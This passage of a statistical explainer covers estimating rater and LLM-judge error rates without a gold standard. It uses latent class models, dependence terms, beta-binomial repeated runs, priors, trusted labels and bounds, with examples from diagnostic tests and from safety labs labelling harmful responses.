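Pepe and Janes show the same effect in real data, using three hearing tests on 666 people whose true hearing status was known. The real sensitivities were 66%, 63% and 75%, but their formulas give about 84%, 76% and 90%. The model also estimates that 54% had impaired hearing, when the true figure was 42%. A later version of the paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

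### Models that fit equally well

Allowing the classifiers' errors to be correlated would not solve this. The 1,000 responses above fit perfect classifiers and a 74% accurate expert, identical 80% accurate classifiers and a 90% accurate expert, or identical 90% accurate classifiers and an 80% accurate expert. All three combinations predict the same four counts, so the laboratory cannot use goodness of fit to choose among them.

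Adding raters supplies more proportions than unknowns, which makes it possible to reject some models, but Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that this often isn't enough. Assuming the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and the true rate, and with few tests, the usual comparisons of fit may not distinguish the right form from the wrong one. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite other studies in which models with different forms of dependence all fitted well but gave different estimates of accuracy.

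*Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that it is typically very difficult to tell forms of dependence apart with ten tests or fewer. Few laboratories will have ten raters, and if they use judge models built on similar data, those beyond the first few may add little.

### Adding dependence terms

A common way to model dependence is to give each response a hidden quantity *u*, drawn from a standard normal distribution, that affects several raters at once. In safety work, *u* could represent how alarming a response sounds. For rater *k* and true state *d*,

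P(marked harmful) = Φ(*a*ₖ,*d* + σ*u*),

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal curve, *a*ₖ,*d* sets the rater's usual tendency for responses in that state, and σ measures how strongly *u* affects the group. If σ is zero, the raters are independent again. One such term adds one unknown, so the laboratory needs at least four raters.

Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, compared models of this kind for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning. Each of the 623 patients had five test results: a bacterial culture, a genetic test, and three tests that detect the bacterium's proteins. One model assumed the tests' errors were independent, another gave all five tests a shared term, and the last gave a shared term only to the three protein tests, whose errors might be similar.

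Forty-one patients tested positive on all five tests. The independence model predicted 34, the model with a term for all five tests predicted 42, and the model with a term for the protein tests predicted 40. On the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra unknowns, the protein-test model beat the independence model by 29.6 points and the five-test model by 12.0. The overall tests of fit narrowly failed to reject the protein-test model and rejected the other two.

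With this model, the culture's estimated sensitivity was 82%, with an interval from 70% to 90%, and the estimated infection rate was 10.5%, compared with 9.0% from the culture alone. These estimates are plausible because the bacterium often dies before it can grow in the laboratory. But even the best model failed a check on two pairs of tests, and Albert and Dodd's warning applies to a panel of five tests.

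In the study, 15 of the 32 possible combinations of results never occurred, and standard significance tests are unreliable with so many empty cells. Asselineau and colleagues therefore simulated 500 datasets from each model to see how well a correct model would fit, and they ran each fit from 100 starting points. A safety laboratory would face the same problem of empty cells if harm were rare and it had only a few hundred responses.

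*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends that analysts choose the dependence terms in advance, based on what they know about how the tests work. For a panel of two experts and three judges from the same model family, the obvious choice is a term for dependence among the judges. If the experts trained on the same rubric that the judges receive in their prompt, the laboratory may also need a term for dependence among all five raters.

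### Asking one judge ten times

One way to create extra raters is to run the same judge several times on each response. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested how much information this adds. Seven open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged 250 answers that people had already labelled, ten times with each of three versions of the prompt, which gave 52,500 judgments in total.

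If two runs on the same item have a correlation of ρ once the true state is fixed, then *N* runs are worth only

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. On the 150 answers that were about half correct, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across models and prompts, so ten runs were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Even an unlimited number of runs could not be worth more than 1/ρ, which is 2 at best here.

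Treating the ten runs as independent has the same effect as using the identical classifiers described above. Most items get a count of 0 or 10, and the statistical model treats this consistency as accuracy. It underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, typically by 31 percentage points.

Zhang and Martinez replace it with a *beta-binomial* model, in which each item has its own chance of a "yes" from the judge. That chance is drawn from a beta distribution whose average depends on the item's true state. The model adds one unknown, ρ, for the spread of the distribution. It needs at least four runs per item, but four can still leave two solutions, so Zhang and Martinez recommend five or more. The table gives the share of settings in which each model's 95% interval contained the value calculated from human labels.

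| Model | Questions | True rate | Rate of accepting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | Standard | 62% | 0% |
| Independent runs | Hard | 52% | 0% |
| Beta-binomial | Standard | 90% | 90% |
| Beta-binomial | Hard | 90% | 57% |

The beta-binomial intervals reflect the uncertainty much better but are not very informative. On the standard questions, the intervals for the rate of accepting wrong answers averaged 53 percentage points wide. The error in the estimated true rate also depends heavily on the judge. It averaged 2.7 points when *J* was above 0.8 and 33.5 points when *J* was below 0.2.

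In simulations with ten runs, the beta-binomial model was nearly unbiased up to a ρ of 0.25. It underestimated the sum of the error rates by 10 points at a ρ of 0.75 and by 19 points at 0.90. Several of the real judges had correlations in that range. The model also infers repeated mistakes from the assumed shape of the beta distribution, because ten wrong "yes" answers produce the same count as ten correct ones. Assuming a different shape could give different estimates of the error rates.

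### Prior knowledge and trusted labels

A Bayesian analysis combines the labels with a *prior*, a distribution that describes what the laboratory already believes about the error rates. Menten and Lesaffre use priors to incorporate earlier studies of imperfect reference tests. A prior makes it possible to fit a model with more unknowns than proportions, but the labels can't correct the prior where they contain no information about the unknowns.

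Suppose an expert and a classifier each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the true rate is 10%. The laboratory is sure of the expert's sensitivity but thinks the expert's specificity could be anywhere from 95% to 99%. Assuming independent errors, the true rate could then be from 10% to 14%, and the classifier's sensitivity from 90% down to 66%. Every expert specificity in the laboratory's range fits the labels equally well, so the final estimate depends on the prior. The labels rule out an expert specificity of 93%, because the classifier's sensitivity would have to exceed 100%. A laboratory that uses priors should show how the results change under different ones.

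Highly trusted labels for a few responses provide information that the panel's labels cannot. In the example with identical classifiers, a trusted reviewer would side with the classifiers in only 31% of the disagreements. If the reviewer read three of these disagreements, chosen at random, there would be a 97% chance of finding at least one that the classifiers got wrong, which would rule out the solution in which the classifiers are perfect. Estimating the error rates requires more labels, including some for responses on which everyone agreed.

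Zhang and Martinez measured the benefit of adding human labels by revealing them for a tenth of the items, up to a maximum of 15, and refitting the beta-binomial model. The average error in the estimated true rate fell from 12.2 to 2.7 points for judges that did better than chance, and from 27.3 to 4.0 for the others. However, they chose the items so that the share of correct answers among them nearly matched the share in the whole set, so the labels alone nearly revealed the true rate. An estimate from 15 randomly chosen labels alone would have a standard error of about 13 points. The labels also didn't improve the model's identification of which individual answers were correct.

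*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) uses a limited number of labels to calibrate judges, and contrasts this with methods that model judges' biases and correlations without any labels. In safety work, calibration mainly requires senior reviewers' time, because the trusted labels have to be better than the experts' ordinary ones.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

The laboratory can also drop the assumption of independence and report a range of possible error rates. Some limits on that range require no model. In the earlier example, each classifier disagrees with the expert on 26% of responses. At least one of the two is wrong each time, so their error rates must add up to at least 26%. If a trusted check showed that the expert is wrong on at most 12% of responses, each classifier would have to be wrong on at least 14%.

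Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that a panel's labels can't narrow down the true rate of harmful responses if there is no limit on how the raters' errors depend on each other. All the raters might be reacting to something unrelated to harm, in which case any true rate from 0 to 100% would fit the labels. Assuming that harmful responses get at least as many flags as harmless ones doesn't help, because both could still get the same number.

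Outside information about accuracy does narrow the range. If the classifier flags a share *p* of responses, and its sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity at least *b*, then

(*p* + *b* − 1)/*b* ≤ θ ≤ *p*/*a*,

with a negative lower limit counted as 0 and an upper limit above 1 counted as 1. Suppose the classifier flags 12.5% of responses, and trusted labels show a sensitivity of at least 70% and a specificity of at least 93%. The true rate is then between 5.9% and 17.9%. These limits hold however strongly the raters' errors are correlated, but the minimum values have to apply to the material under test.

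The laboratory can use unanimous labels in a similar way. In the table of three raters, all three flagged 6.5% of responses and all three cleared 77.2%. If trusted reviewers establish that at least 95% of the flagged group are harmful and at least 98% of the cleared group are harmless, the true rate of harmful responses must be between 6.2% and 24.4%. The range is wide because the 16% of responses on which the raters disagreed could all be harmless or all be harmful.

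Recording which rater gave which label helps because two flags from the best judges are stronger evidence than two from the worst, and a vote count does not distinguish them. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer used the labels of three language models to estimate a range for the share of toxic texts. The range was about half as wide when they used each model's own accuracy as when they used only the number of votes.
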